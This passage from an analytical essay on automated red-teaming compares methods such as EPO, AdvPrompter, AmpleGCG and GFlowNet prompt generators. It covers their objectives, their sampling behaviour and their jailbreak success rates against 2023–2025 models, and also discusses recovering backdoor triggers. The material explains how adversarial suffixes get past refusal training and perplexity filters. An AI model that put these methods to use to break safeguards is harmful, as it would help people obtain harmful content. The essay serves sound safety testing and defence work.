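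Rewriting gave a higher activation than plain EPO on 57% of features, and inpainting did so on 60%. The comparison covered only about half of the features, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (47–66% and 51–70%). On stories, rewriting beat plain EPO 68.8% of the time and used fewer shortcuts, inserting the target word in two of the 20 stories. GPT-4o working alone beat rewriting on stories 83.3% of the time, but it was given the target word, which the rewriting prompt did not reveal. On features, where the right words are harder to guess, plain EPO beat GPT-4o 97.3% of the time.

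Both additions bring in text written by a language model, which makes the candidates more natural. The program still keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, so the additions improve its search for high scores but don't make it sample from a distribution.

### Errors in two models at once

The fluency term depends on a language model's estimate of how probable a text is, and a search can exploit errors in that estimate too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem while training a classifier to filter out text in which somebody gets injured. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe the project, which trained the classifier on examples designed to make it fail. A former member of the team later recalled trying several gradient-based searches for such examples. If the text generator was small and the team had not tuned the probability threshold well, the search often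 returned what looked like random words. These were adversarial examples for both models, because the generator gave them a fairly high probability and the classifier rated them as unlikely to involve an injury.

This is a recollection without figures, but the mathematics makes it plausible. Suppose the model's log-probability for a prompt is the right value plus an error. The search then maximises

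$$f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\left[\log P_{\text{true}}(x) + \text{error}(x)\right],$$

and favours prompts with a large positive error. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because the error then counts for more as well. A better fluency model should help, and Thompson and colleagues did find that larger ones gave prompts that were easier to understand.

Researchers who reimplemented EPO for Google's small Gemma model in 2024 had a milder version of the same problem. At the start of a text, the model gave high probability to odd word fragments such as "increa" and "secon", and these soon dominated the first position in their prompts. They fixed this by putting the usual chat opening before each prompt.

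Sampling is much less sensitive than search to isolated errors in the model. If a model wrongly gives one string of gibberish a probability of $10^{-19}$, about that of an ordinary 12-token passage, someone drawing samples will practically never see it, but a search can find it directly. Errors affect sampling only when their total probability is substantial, as it is for unlikely tokens in plain sampling from GPT-2.

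According to the same recollection, the searches didn't seem to improve the classifier's training much either.

### When an extreme prompt is what the tester needs

An unrepresentative prompt can still be informative. EPO's prompts showed that the "example" neuron also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "example f.ie." that hardly anyone would write. These suggest that several phrases each add to the neuron's activation. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 strongest examples in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. Graham and colleagues found a feature whose published description was misleading. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the description barely activated it, while EPO's prompts showed that it responded mostly to the number 1.

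Thompson and colleagues also argue that search is far more efficient than random sampling. They estimate that, for randomly chosen directions in the model's activations, matching EPO's results would take around a trillion prompts made of random tokens. They base this on a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, which would actually take about 31 trillion. But a scan of 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than EPO when the researchers allowed only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, so EPO's advantage in this test came from unusual text.

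Search did poorly at finding hidden triggers in ContextBench, though this should be its best case. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. If that trigger is three specific tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, three random tokens match it about once in $10^{14}$ tries. EPO recovered a one-token password in only 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and neither method ever recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole password is present, which means that partial matches can't guide the search.

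In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that some backdoors often activate when the prompt contains only part of the trigger. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

A search can also find prompts that produce the target output without finding the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model and told the entrants which outputs they produced. On scales from 0 to 1, the winning team scored 0.987 for making the model produce those outputs, but 0.167 for the similarity of its prompts to the real triggers. Randomly sampled sentences of the right general kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity. Many other strings produced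 the same outputs, and the real triggers were not consistently local peaks of the objectives the entrants used, so a search that started at a real trigger could have moved away from it.

So the search was very good at showing that the model could produce a known output, but almost useless for learning what would trigger that output in practice. A better score can help. When Graham and colleagues trained a simple detector on examples of one trigger and used its output as the score, EPO's prompts elicited the hidden behaviour nearly 100% of the time. But a tester who has such examples already knows much of what the search is supposed to discover.

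Bullwinkel and colleagues combine sampling with search. Because models with backdoors often memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, the researchers first generate 510 texts from the suspect model, using varied sampling settings and beam searches. They then look for recurring fragments and score only those as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The sampling step depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

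## AdvPrompter and what distribution it learns

A search like Greedy Coordinate Gradient starts from scratch for every prompt and can take 20 minutes or more each time. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model to predict what such a search would find. The trained model writes a prompt in one or two seconds.

In AdvPrompter, the tester starts with an *instruction* that the model under test should refuse, and the generator writes a suffix to follow it. The suffix succeeds if the model complies. The generator therefore has a separate distribution of suffixes for each instruction.

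### The loss and the posterior behind it

Write $i$ for the instruction, $s$ for the suffix and $y$ for the opening of a compliant reply, a fixed text with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The search tries to minimise

$$L(s) = -\sum_k \frac{1}{k}\log P(y_k \mid i, s, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) \;-\; \lambda \log p(s \mid i).$$

The first term is large when the model under test is unlikely to begin its reply with $y$. The second is large when the suffix is improbable under a base model, here Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. As in EPO, $\lambda$ sets the weight on fluency.

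Suppose for a moment that $\lambda$ and all the weights $1/k$ were equal to one. Then

$$e^{-L(s)} = P(y \mid i, s)\,p(s \mid i),$$

and by Bayes' rule this is proportional to $P(s \mid i, y)$, the *posterior* distribution of suffixes. If someone drew a suffix from the base model and the model under test then opened its reply with $y$, the posterior would give the probability of each suffix having been the one drawn. It is the tilted distribution at $b=1$, with the probability of $y$ as the behaviour score. Minimising $L$ means looking for its peak.

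The real weights change this. The factors $1/k$ make the first token count most, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing. The first term then no longer corresponds to the probability of $y$, but it still gives a usable score, $r(s) = e^{-\text{first term}}$. The fluency weight has a larger effect. Paulus and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 for most models, and

$$e^{-L(s)} = r(s)\,p(s \mid i)^{100}.$$

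Raising the base probability to the hundredth power turns a broad distribution into a spike. Dividing the loss by $\lambda$ keeps the same best suffix but gives $p(s \mid i)\,r(s)^{1/100}$, the tilted distribution at $b=100$, which is almost the same as the base distribution. In the toy citation example, the request for founding papers is the most likely item in both cases, with practically all of the probability before the division and about 60% after it. We therefore can't tell which distribution a search represents from its best item alone.

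If the formula is taken at face value, a weight of 100 on the fluency term would leave the score with very little influence. Halving a suffix's probability under the base model adds 69 to the loss. The first term would be only about 25 even if all 20 tokens of a reply opening had a probability of one in 1,000. The best suffix of a given length would therefore be close to the base model's most probable continuation, which for GPT-2 was often a loop with a perplexity of about 1.5. AdvPrompter's suffixes for Vicuna-7b had an average perplexity of 12, so either the search stops far from the formula's minimum, or the program scales the two terms differently from the formula.

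The fluency term also grows with every token, which favours short suffixes, much as translation systems favoured the empty string. The published search limits suffixes to 30 tokens, and some of them break off mid-sentence.

### Searching and imitating in turn

Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each instruction, search for a suffix with a low loss that the current generator is also fairly likely to write.
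2. Fine-tune the generator to predict the suffixes found.

The search builds a suffix one token at a time. The generator proposes candidates for the next token, and the program scores each extended suffix with $L$. As the generator improves, it proposes better candidates in the next round of searching. The search needs the output probabilities of the model under test but not its gradients. It is much faster than AutoDAN, an earlier search for readable prompts, mainly because it scores 48 candidates for each new token, while AutoDAN scores about 2,000.

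The first version of the search kept only the best partial suffix at each step and often ended with a poor result. The final version keeps four, which it chooses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{-L/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. This looks like sampling from a distribution, and it lets the search keep a partial suffix that is not currently the best.

The frequencies are still wrong for sampling. The search keeps a partial suffix with a probability that depends on that suffix's own loss, whereas correct sampling would use the total probability of all its possible completions. At the end, the search returns the finished suffix with the lowest loss. If the last four candidates had probabilities in the ratio 30:28:22:20, a sampler would return the first 30% of the time, but this search always returns it. The large fluency weight may also remove most of the randomness.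 If $\tau$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 100, a suffix that is 5% more probable under the base model than an otherwise equal one is over 3,000 times as likely to be drawn.

Paulus and colleagues also store the best suffixes in a *replay buffer*, a fixed-size collection from which the fine-tuning step draws its examples. They say this helps maintain diversity, and it should, because the generator continues to be trained on good suffixes from earlier rounds. But the buffer prioritises suffixes that succeeded and had a low loss, so how often a suffix appears in training has no fixed relation to its posterior probability. Ten passes over the 312 training instructions also produce about 3,100 suffixes, and the buffer holds only 256, so instructions that the model under test firmly refuses may have no suffix in it.

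### What the generator learns

Write $m(s \mid i)$ for the distribution of suffixes that reach the fine-tuning step, and $q(s \mid i)$ for the generator. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim m}[\log q(s \mid i)] = H(m) + D(m\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(m)$ doesn't depend on the generator, so this step minimises the mass-covering KL divergence. But the generator learns to match $m$, the output of a search for low losses, and not the posterior.

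The supervised generator in the Gopher experiment learned from samples of a tilted distribution. AdvPrompter's generator learns from suffixes selected for low loss, which can very quickly narrow the range of suffixes it writes. Suppose one suffix has the lowest loss of all and the generator writes it 1% of the time. A search that compared 48 complete suffixes from the generator and kept the best would return this one 38% of the time. A generator that imitated the search results perfectly would then write it 38% of the time, and the next search would almost always return it.

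The real procedure is less extreme than this because each update changes the generator only a little, the search scores partial suffixes, and different instructions have different best suffixes. The generator probably learns a few good suffixes for each of many instructions. Its output as a whole can look varied even if its suffixes for any one instruction are similar.

Paulus and colleagues call their method *amortised optimisation* and do not claim that it approximates a posterior. Amortising means spreading an upfront expense over time, and here the equivalent of that expense is training. It took about 16 hours for models with 7 billion parameters, roughly the time needed for 47 separate runs of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In slides that accompany the paper, co-author Brandon Amos describes a model that maps each problem directly to an approximate solution. One can train such a model either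 to match known solutions or to do well on the objective itself. AdvPrompter's stated goal is to do well on the objective, but its fine-tuning step trains the model to match solutions found by the search.

Amortisation doesn't have to mean predicting a single best answer. Amos also lists variational inference, which fits a whole distribution, among its uses. The difference lies in the objective. If all the weights were one, the mode-seeking divergence from the posterior would be

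$$D(q\,\|\,\text{posterior}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[L(s)] - H(q) + \log P(y \mid i).$$

AdvPrompter's stated goal has only the first of these terms. Without the entropy $H(q)$, the best possible generator always writes the single suffix with the lowest loss. *VERA* (2025) instead trains a generator to approximate the posterior, which is a form of sampling in proportion to a score.

Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose optimum is a tilted distribution. It worked when they trained on a single instruction, but the success rate did not improve when they trained on the full training set. They suggest this was because there were too many possible tokens at each step (32,000) and too few successful suffixes to learn from.

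### Results on models from 2023

The experiments used AdvBench, a collection of 520 instructions, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A reply counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The percentages in the following table come from the April 2024 version of the paper, and each is an average over three training runs. All the models in the table date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results help explain the method but are not a guide to today's models.

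| Model under test | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | Perplexity of suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 33.4% | 87.5% | 12.0 |
| Vicuna-13b | 19.5% | 67.5% | 15.9 |
| Llama2-7b (chat version) | 1.0% | 7.7% | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7b | 54.3% | 96.1% | 41.6 |
| Falcon-7b | 78.8% | 98.1% | 10.0 |
| Pythia-12b (chat version) | 80.3% | 100.0% | 7.1 |

AdvPrompter clearly produced more fluent text than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, whose suffixes for Vicuna-7b had a perplexity of about 91,000. It was much less successful against Llama 2, whose developers had trained it more thoroughly to refuse. Starting from a generator already trained on suffixes for Vicuna-13b raised ASR@10 against Llama 2 to 46.1%, but also increased perplexity to 159.

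When Paulus and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, they added a second collection of instructions, HarmBench. They also changed the abstract's description of the results from "state-of-the-art" to "highly competitive".

Matching refusal phrases is a crude way to judge replies. It misses replies that apologise and then comply, and it counts harmless replies without an apology as successes. Paulus and colleagues therefore also used StrongREJECT, a GPT-4-based judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1. The averages below are for one try and for the best of ten.

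| | Phrase matching, 1 try | StrongREJECT, 1 try | Phrase matching, 10 tries | StrongREJECT, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b, AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 22.7 | 87.5 | 72.8 |
| Vicuna-7b, Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 36.7 | 46.0 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7b, AdvPrompter | 54.3 | 35.1 | 96.1 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7b, Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 46.2 | 41.4 | 99.0 | 89.3 |

The paper says that the methods rank in the same order under StrongREJECT, the stricter judge, as under phrase matching. That is true for ten tries, but with one try on Mistral-7b, AdvPrompter is ahead under phrase matching and behind under StrongREJECT.

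A likely reason, reported in *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025), is that AdvPrompter often writes suffixes that turn the instruction into a harmless request, which the model under test then answers properly. The loss makes this almost inevitable, because it rewards a compliant opening and a fluent suffix, and making the request harmless is an easy way to get both. EPO used the second meaning of "rash" in much the same way. Amos also acknowledges in his slides that a fixed target text "can only go so far" as an objective.

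Di and colleagues' other main criticism is that AdvPrompter's success rate is low. When they trained it against Llama3-8B, it reached an ASR@1 of 39.1% on the training instructions but only 12.5% on the test instructions. A gap that large suggests that much of what the generator learned was specific to its training instructions.

### What a rise from one try to ten shows

When discussing their results on further models, Paulus and colleagues attribute part of the gain from ten tries to the diversity of the suffixes. In their main tests, the model under test always gave the same reply to the same prompt, so ten identical suffixes would have produced ten identical replies. The rise from 33.4% to 87.5% on Vicuna-7b therefore shows that, for some instructions, the suffixes differed in ways that changed whether the model complied.

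The differences could still be trivial. Suppose one generator writes ten slight rewordings of one idea, another writes ten unrelated ideas, and each prompt has an independent one-in-three chance of working. Both generators would succeed at least once in 98% of cases. Their ASR@10 would be the same, although a developer would learn much more from the unrelated ideas.

The figures do contain some information about the instructions. If every suffix independently had a 33.4% chance of working on Vicuna-7b, ASR@10 would be 98.3%, well above the observed 87.5%. Both observed figures would fit if suffixes worked 38% of the time for 88% of the instructions and never for the rest. Many other patterns would fit too, including one in which the suffixes for an instruction tend to succeed or fail together because they are similar. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives 9.6% against an observed 7.7%,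 a difference of only about two of the 104 test instructions.

Paulus and colleagues also ran the untrained base model as a generator, and its success rate rose with the number of tries too. They conclude that variation in the suffixes generally helps. Since the rise also occurs without training, it is not evidence that AdvPrompter's training produces variety. A better test would compare how varied the suffixes for the same instruction are before and after training, as Tava later did for reward-trained generators.

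Their experiment on improving the models under test gives some indirect evidence. They had AdvPrompter write 2,000 prompts for Vicuna-7b and for Mistral-7b, and fine-tuned each model to refuse them. On the validation instructions, ASR@6 fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna-7b and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral-7b, with almost no change in scores on a test of general knowledge. But when they resumed training AdvPrompter against the improved models, its success rate recovered to roughly a third of its earlier level. The 2,000 prompts had evidently not covered every kind of suffix that works, even among those the same method could find.

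*DiffusionAttacker* (2024), which introduces a competing method, used Self-BLEU to measure the variety of AdvPrompter's outputs on 900 instructions and four models. Lower Self-BLEU values mean less shared wording.

| Model under test | Greedy Coordinate Gradient | AdvPrompter | DiffusionAttacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.612 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.658 | 0.481 | 0.445 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.627 | 0.453 | 0.427 |
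| Alpaca-7b (safety-tuned) | 0.594 | 0.491 | 0.436 |

AdvPrompter's wording was less repetitive than the gradient search's and nearly as varied as the new method's. But the comparison pools the texts for all the instructions, so a generator that produced only one suffix per instruction could still score well. The gradient search's high repetition scores are also odd, because near-random strings should share few phrases. If the measured texts included the instructions, the repetition may come from wording that the instructions share.

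*VERA-V* (2025) adapts the posterior approach to models that also accept images. It reports a Self-BLEU of about 0.44 for its prompts and takes this as confirmation that they cover several modes. AdvPrompter scored nearly as low without an entropy term. The two scores come from different tasks and can't be compared closely, but a score in this range is only weak evidence that a generator has learned a whole distribution.

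### Learning from all the successes

Keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss also discards many that work. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined the candidates that Greedy Coordinate Gradient considers during a search. Many suffixes with a low loss failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded. In the low-loss failures, most of the reply opening was probable but its first token was not, so the model began with a refusal and continued in the same way. (AdvPrompter's weights of $1/k$ address this problem.)

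For 30 instructions, Liao and Sun compared trying only the lowest-loss suffix with trying every candidate from the search. On the chat version of Llama 2, trying every candidate raised the share of instructions with at least one success from 20% to 77% and found an average of about 12,300 working suffixes per instruction. On Vicuna-7b, the average was about 46,200. Part of the rise comes from the very large number of tries, but the counts show that a single "best" suffix represents very little of the set of working suffixes.

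AmpleGCG is a generator trained on the successful suffixes for 318 instructions. In a test with Llama 2, it wrote 200 suffixes for each of 100 other instructions, and at least one suffix worked for 99% of those instructions. Only about 11 of the 200 worked on average, so a single suffix had roughly a 5% chance of working. With 1,000 suffixes per instruction, about 38 worked.

Liao and Sun describe AmpleGCG as capturing the distribution of adversarial suffixes. Its training set is much broader than AdvPrompter's, but it consists of the strings that a search happened to visit. Each step of the search changes one token of the current best suffix, so thousands of the successes may be near-copies of one another. The average edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into another) was 28 among the candidates from the separate searches, compared with 70 among AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes.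 AmpleGCG's suffixes were more varied partly because Liao and Sun generated them with a form of beam search that penalises similarity between its outputs, which also means that they were not random samples from the generator.

AmpleGCG also has no fluency term. Its suffixes are gibberish, which Liao and Sun acknowledge would rarely occur in real use. In a test by Di and colleagues on 27 instructions, a perplexity filter reduced AmpleGCG's success rate from 96% to zero. A tester could use AmpleGCG to find many different weaknesses, but not to learn how often users would run into one.

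Di and colleagues' method, ProAdvPrompter, combines the two approaches. Its first stage resembles AdvPrompter's search and imitation, with a fixed template around each instruction. In the second stage, the generator writes several suffixes per instruction by ordinary sampling, then trains on those that succeed. One round of this raised ASR@10 on the training instructions from 53% to 83% for Llama 2, as judged by a safety classifier. On the test instructions, the finished generator reached an ASR@1 of 82%, as measured by phrase matching. The improvement over AdvPrompter comes partly from the template, which had almost no success alone but made the first stage much more effective.

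The second stage is closer to sampling from a tilted distribution. Let $q_0$ be the generator at its start and $r(s)$ the probability that a suffix succeeds. If fine-tuning reproduced the successful examples exactly, one round would give a generator proportional to $q_0(s)\,r(s)$, and $n$ rounds would give

$$q_n(s) \propto q_0(s)\,r(s)^n,$$

which is a tilted distribution with $b = 1/n$. Two suffixes that start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 60% of the time would be in the ratio 7.6 to 1 after five rounds. That is far slower than the narrowing in the best-of-48 example. If the model under test always gives the same reply to the same prompt, each suffix either works or doesn't, and after the first round there is no further narrowing at all.

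However, this tilt starts from the generator left by the first stage, which has already learned from a search for low losses. Di and colleagues also remove instructions with many successful suffixes from the training data, so that the generator concentrates on the harder ones. This raised ASR@10 on both training and test instructions compared with keeping every success. AdvPrompter's replay buffer probably has the opposite effect and favours easy instructions, because their suffixes are the most likely to both succeed and have a low loss.

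## Training a model to sample prompts in proportion to their score

Suppose three equally fluent prompts, A, B and C, have behaviour scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A generator that maximises the score always writes A, although B is nearly as good. A generator that samples in proportion to the scores writes A 50% of the time, B 44% and C 6%. These are the probabilities under the tilted distribution at $b=1$. Other values of $b$ raise each score to the power $1/b$ before the rescaling:

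| $b$ | Power | A (0.9) | B (0.8) | C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 35.8% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At $b=0.01$, the target is so sharp that B turns up only about once in 130,000 draws, and sampling gives the same result as maximising.

A sharp target also magnifies errors in the scores. If a tester estimated each score from 20 replies, B's estimate would match or exceed A's about a quarter of the time. Such an error would hardly change the test set at $b=1$, but at $b=0.01$ it could replace one prompt with another.

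### Trajectory balance

A moderate value of $b$ helps only if training reaches the target distribution. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to build objects piece by piece, so that each finished object appears with a probability proportional to its reward. In many applications, the same object can be built in several orders, but a text written from left to right can be built in only one, which simplifies the mathematics.

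The usual training loss for text comes from Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$L(x) = \left[\log Z_\theta + \log q(x) - \log R(x)\right]^2, \qquad R(x) = p(x)\,r(x)^{1/b}.$$

The reward $R(x)$ is the tilted distribution before rescaling. Computing it requires the base model's probability for the prompt and some scored replies from the model under test. The term $\log q(x)$ is the generator's log-probability for the prompt, summed over the prompt's tokens. $Z_\theta$ is a trainable number that is the same for every prompt. It starts as a guess and should converge to the true constant $Z$.

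The loss is zero when $q(x) = R(x)/Z_\theta$. If this holds for every possible prompt, $Z_\theta$ must equal $Z$ because the probabilities sum to one, so the generator samples exactly from $t$. Whitammer and colleagues prove this for GFlowNets in general.

For the three prompts at $b=1$, we can leave out the base probabilities because they are equal, which makes $Z$ equal to 1.8. Suppose the generator currently writes each prompt a third of the time. The quantity inside the square brackets, the log error, is then:

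| Prompt | Reward | Log error if $Z_\theta = 1.8$ | Log error if $Z_\theta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.79 | 2.30 |

A negative error means the generator writes the prompt too rarely. With the right constant, training makes A and B more likely and C less likely, until the proportions reach 50%, 44% and 6%. With a constant of 3, the loss pushes down the probability of all three prompts, including the best one.

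If the generator trains only on large batches of prompts it has just written, an error in the constant $Z_\theta$ doesn't affect the average update, which follows the gradient of $D(q\,\|\,t)$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target and the same mode-seeking direction, so trajectory balance has no built-in protection against losing variety.

The loss has the practical advantage of also working on prompts from other sources, such as a store of earlier successes or samples drawn at a higher temperature. Suppose the generator's probability of writing B has fallen to one in a million. Its own batches will almost never contain B, but if B is drawn from the store, its loss is about 169, and training strongly pushes B's probability back up. For stored prompts, however, an error in the constant no longer cancels out.

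Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, used GFlowNet training to make language models sample from distributions that they can't sample from directly. In one test, they asked the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J for a random whole number between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training, with a loss that also balances parts of a text, made the distribution almost uniform, reducing its KL divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

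Nothing in the reinforcement learning objective here favoured a uniform distribution, so the comparison reflects the choice of target more than the training method. There are also only about a hundred numbers, so training can visit every one many times, which is impossible with prompts.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL to sample a sentence that continues a given text, with probability proportional to the whole sentence's probability raised to the power $1/T$, where the temperature $T$ is below 1. As $T$ approaches zero, this target narrows to the most probable sentence. At low temperatures, the most probable of eight samples from the GFlowNet was more probable than the best sentence from a beam search designed for variety. With five times as many beams, the beam search found sentences of similar probability, but the GFlowNet's were still more varied.

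### From random numbers to test prompts

Lee and colleagues used the method to generate test prompts. Their generator was the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and they first trained it on 3,003 harmful prompts from existing collections. They set $b$ to 0.1, so their target raises scores to the tenth power, as in the third row of the three-prompt table.

For each prompt, the researchers took five replies and averaged the logarithms of the classifier's scores. This penalises prompts that work only some of the time. If four replies score 0.9 and the fifth 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.37. The reward raises the average to the tenth power, which makes it about 900 times smaller for this prompt than it would be with the ordinary average.

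Lee and colleagues tested five models: GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last three had safety training, and all five are weak by current standards. GFlowNet training produced prompts that were both successful and varied on GPT-2 and Dolly, but the success rate dropped sharply on the three safety-trained models. They suspect that successes were too rare for the generator to learn from.

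They therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from GFlowNet training that scored above 0.7 and had a base log-probability above −100, then trained the original generator to predict those prompts. This is ordinary likelihood training, as used for the supervised generator in the Gopher experiment, but the examples come from a more exploratory search.

The table gives success rates for generators trained against Gemma-2b-it. The same prompts then went to other models, to see whether they transferred.

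| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Supervised training on existing prompts | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
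| GFlowNet and likelihood training | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

(An appendix table gives 26.7% and 15.0% for the first two methods on Gemma-2b-it, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, ended up producing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on Gemma-2b-it and Mistral-7b, but on none of the other nine models in the transfer test. The prompts from existing examples were varied but mostly failed. Novelty rewards gave varied prompts that never worked on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b. Hong and colleagues had more success with such rewards against a version of Llama 2, but they used a different classifier. Only the two-stage method combined high success with variety. Against Llama-2-7b, 62.7% of its prompts worked, with an average cosine distance of 0.68 between them.

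Of the two-stage prompts trained against Llama-2-7b, 65% also worked on GPT-4o, which Lee and colleagues could only query.

The choice of classifier mattered a lot. When a hate-speech classifier scored Llama-2-7b's replies, the generator learned to write hostile requests about invented groups of people. Llama-2-7b refused these requests, but the classifier rated some of the refusals above 0.9. Llama Guard, a classifier built to judge chatbot replies, rated the same refusals at 0.02 or less.

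### Why likelihood training was needed

Lee and colleagues say they added the second stage mainly because score and fluency are hard to balance. They list three grammatical, high-scoring prompts. A short one had a base log-probability of −26, while two longer and clumsier ones had −83 and −88. The target makes the short prompt around $10^{25}$ times as likely as either of the others. When they varied $b$ from 0.01 to 1, GFlowNet training alone produced prompts that were either less varied or less successful, while the results after likelihood training depended much less on $b$.

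The balance can't be the whole explanation, because the generator doesn't seem to have reached its target distribution. Suppose 4% of the base distribution's prompts score 0.9, roughly matching the supervised generator's success rate on Gemma-2b-it, and the rest score 0.1. With the scores raised to the tenth power, practically every sample from the target distribution would succeed, but the GFlowNet succeeded 11.6% of the time.

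GFlowNet training was still useful for finding successful prompts. It ran for 5,000 updates of 128 prompts each, and about half of the prompts, or 320,000, were new. Against Llama-2-7b, this produced 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds. The supervised generator's prompts worked on that model about 0.17% of the time, so 320,000 of them would have given only about 540 successes.

Likelihood training doesn't preserve exact proportionality to the score, because every prompt that passes the thresholds counts equally. In the example of three prompts, A and B would each get half of the probability and C none, whatever the value of $b$ during the search. The training set also contains more of the kinds of prompt that the search found more often. The generator's proportions therefore depend on the thresholds and the history of the search, as well as on the scores.

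This matters little if the aim is to make a model safer. Lee and colleagues trained a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each method's prompts, then tested every copy on every method's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage prompts gave toxic replies to 3.8% of new prompts from the same generator, while the other copies did so for 81% to 92%. It also did better on prompts it had not been trained on. Prompts written from five examples drew toxic replies from it 1.7% of the time, compared with 15% or more for most of the other copies. Its scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

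Two later studies found less variety. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained GFlowNets against four somewhat newer models and found that the prompts still clustered in a few categories that were easy to exploit. Their examples include three near-identical requests for the same kind of private information. To increase variety, they train the model under test to refuse the prompts found so far, restart the generator from its original state and repeat. This added 6% to the computation. They also trained models on each method's prompts and attacked them with the other method. The new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, while the plain GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new method's prompts. As with novelty rewards, though, the combined prompts are not samples from any one distribution.

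In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used the two-stage method with a Qwen3 generator against Gemma 3. The success rate rose from 8% for the supervised generator to 79%, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They acknowledge that the similarity is still high.

### Removing the learned constant

The trainable constant $Z_\theta$ is one suspected cause of the trouble. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), a paper on scheduling computations, says that a wrong estimate of this constant can reverse the direction of an update, as it did for A and B when the constant was 3.

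Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested how much the constant contributes when training models to solve mathematics problems. Each problem needs its own constant, which a small extra network predicts. When they replaced these predictions with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. This makes sense if most of the training texts were recent, because errors in the constant then cancel on average. The errors still make individual updates erratic. With the learned constant, gradients exceeded a million in 55 of 421 training steps.

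Liu and colleagues replaced the network with an average over the batch. In a test with adversarial prompts, training with the learned constant failed to converge, while their version reached an average ASR@1 of 82.5% on AdvBench and 79.5% on HarmBench. Their diversity scores come from the mathematics problems, so they don't measure how varied the adversarial prompts were.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also describes a batch estimate and a system in which several copies of the generator search while another trains. For test prompts, this made training about seven times faster. The paper also lists results for Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet training without the second stage. A GPT-2 generator succeeded 96.6% of the time against GPT-2, with an average cosine distance of 0.65. A larger Llama generator succeeded every time against Llama 3.1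 8B, but the distance was only 0.32. So GFlowNet training can produce too few successes or too little variety.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, published at ICML, remove the constant by comparing prompts in pairs:

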